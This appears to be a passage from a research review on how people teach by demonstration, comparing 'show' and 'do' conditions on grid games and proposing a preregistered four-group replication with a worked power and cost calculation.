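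Comparing scores can miss teaching, since the Show and Do groups on the coloured grid also earned similar totals but took different paths. That is less likely in this game, because earning the maximum score largely determines which objects a player collects. Playing well was also a reasonable way to teach. Learners who watched demonstrations averaged about 100 points, compared with 59 for people who had to work out the values alone.

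A learner who sees the teacher collect a pink circle still cannot tell whether pink objects, circles or only pink circles are valuable. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of every colour. Those whose teachers could see the same shapes and colours and describe them in words learned the most valuable combination better. The teachers who gave demonstrations either did not notice the ambiguity or could not resolve it in eight seconds. About half of them could not see the colours and shapes at all, so they could not plan a lesson about them.

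A larger, preregistered study found much the same behaviour. In the second experiment of *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75 per cent) earned the highest possible score. The experiment had no group playing alone, so we cannot tell whether the remaining quarter contained lessons or mistakes. Ho is an author of both studies, so they do not come from an entirely separate group, but they show that the behaviour on the coloured grid does not carry over to every teaching task.

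Live feedback might explain part of the contrast. Teachers in these games watched the learner play before each demonstration and had several more chances if the learner misunderstood, whereas teachers on the coloured grid had one chance per rule and never saw the result. The time limit and the types of object also differed, so feedback is only one possible explanation.

### Recognising a demonstration

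Research on how people recognise communication can help show whether detours tell an observer that someone is teaching. A movement with no apparent goal can look communicative, as in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*. But *Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the lack of an apparent goal is not always the strongest cue. In that study, 30 students watched one-second videos of everyday actions, such as twisting a puzzle cube, and rated how communicative each one was from 1 to 7.

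The actress made the same movement in three settings. The average rating was 4.2 when she held the object, 5.3 when it lay untouched within reach, and 3.9 when there was no object. People identified the intended action 85 per cent of the time with the object nearby and 42 per cent of the time without it. An action therefore seemed most communicative when viewers could recognise its purpose but see that it was not achieving that purpose.

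On the coloured grid, this would suggest that a loop over safe squares on the way to the goal looks more like teaching than aimless wandering does. The comparison is loose, because filmed gestures have little in common with moves on a board. The second experiment by Royka and colleagues is closer to the grid task. Observers' intuitions about which efficient paths were signals matched how often people in the signalling condition had taken those paths. So observers can recognise some signals without any detour, which may be another reason why telling them the demonstrator's purpose had so little effect.

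Most of the more recent experiments with human teachers did not compare teaching with doing. The two 2026 studies described earlier instead compared kinds of learner and kinds of request.

### What small grids do to the size of the effect

A NeurIPS reviewer summarised the evidence in the 2016 paper as "two simple navigation experiments". Simple tasks make the models testable, but they also affect how large the difference between showing and doing appears.

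On a small board with a short, obvious route, people who are only doing the task behave similarly, which makes the standardised difference larger. If people varied twice as much, as they might when cooking a meal, the standardised difference would be half as large for the same gap.

The number of possible answers also matters. Demonstrators had to distinguish three goals, eight reward functions or two types of jumper, depending on the experiment. The live game from 2023 had 256 possible rules, because each of eight kinds of object could be worth plus or minus one point. Learners who watched demonstrations did well with simple rules, but when the true rule was complex, they tended to infer a simpler one.

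In the belief-directed model, the incentive to teach can shrink quickly as the number of colours grows. Suppose all the colours on a grid are safe and, as in the earlier examples, one telling step on a colour makes the observer 81 per cent sure that it is safe. With three colours, one such step on each raises the observer's belief in the full reward function from 12.5 to 53 per cent. At a teaching weight of 10, that increase is worth about 4.1 points, or 1.4 per step. With ten colours, there are 1,024 possible reward functions, and one telling step on each colour raises the belief from 0.1 to only 12 per cent. That increase is worth 1.2 points, or 0.12 per step.

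Real teachers might not give up so easily, because a partner who knows half of the colours is better off than one who knows none, whereas in the model only belief in the complete answer counts. With more colours, teachers would also have more to show that doers would miss, which could widen the difference between the groups. We cannot tell from the existing data which of these influences would be stronger.

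The lack of a penalty for detours probably increased the number of loops on the coloured grid, but it is not enough to produce them, since people in the fruit task could also wander without penalty and did not. The jumper task shows that people still do some teaching when it carries a penalty, but not how much the penalty reduced it, because the jumper and coloured-grid tasks differ in many other ways.

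Small samples tend to exaggerate effects as well. With 29 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.53 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.4, such an experiment would detect it only about a third of the time, and every significant result would be an overestimate. We do not know whether this happened here, but the possibility is a good reason to plan a replication around a smaller effect than the published ones.

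### A replication that would settle it

The coloured grid is the best task to repeat, because it is the basis of the work on algorithms and nobody outside the original group has collected new paths for it. A separate team could recruit from a different website and publish its hypotheses and analysis in advance. It should use many layouts, a different one in each round, and in some of them the shortest route should already cross every safe colour. If Royka and colleagues are right, people will teach on those grids without detours.

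Four groups would separate the main explanations:

| Group | Who watches the demonstrator? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do | Nobody | Baseline for Show |
| Informed watcher | Someone who already knows which colours are safe | With Show, to test the effect of having an audience |
| Show | A future learner | With Do, to repeat the original experiment |
| Live Show | A learner who plays a new grid after each demonstration, while the demonstrator watches | With Show, to test the effect of feedback |

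Each demonstrator would play 24 rounds, one for each combination of the eight reward functions and three penalties. The game would deduct 0, 0.25 or 1 point for every step beyond the shortest safe route and display the penalty before each round. Varying the penalty within each person is efficient and does not reveal to participants that the study compares showing with doing.

In the earlier model fits, the average Show participant appeared to value taking an observer from complete uncertainty to certainty at about 4.6 points. A detour of six extra steps would lose 1.5 points at 0.25 points per step and 6 points at 1 point per step, so typical teachers should still make an informative six-step detour at the lower rate and skip it at the higher one. If they skipped it even at the lower rate, the loops of 2016 would owe much more to there being no penalty for moving than the fitted model implies.

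The study would need about 170 people in each of the four groups, or 680 demonstrators in total, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4, about half the size of the original estimates. This allows for three planned comparisons with a combined false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In the 2020 game, 33 of the 200 pairs did not finish. At that rate, the team would have to start with about 205 live pairs to end up with 170.

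Every demonstrator should also have their own learner, who watches the demonstrations and then plays new grids for points, including some with no white route to the goal. In the live group the learner is the demonstrator's partner, and in the other groups the learner watches the recordings later. Each pair then provides one independent result, unlike in the original studies, where several observers watched the same person. Paying all 1,360 participants $12 an hour for half an hour would cost about $8,200 before bonuses and fees.

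If the Show and Do groups had the same average, the 95 per cent interval for the standardised difference would run from about −0.21 to 0.21, which would rule out an effect even a third as large as the original. If the groups differed but people with an informed watcher made as many detours as the Show group, having an audience would explain the difference better than teaching would. If live teachers took short routes and their learners scored as well as other learners, the detours would look like a substitute for feedback.
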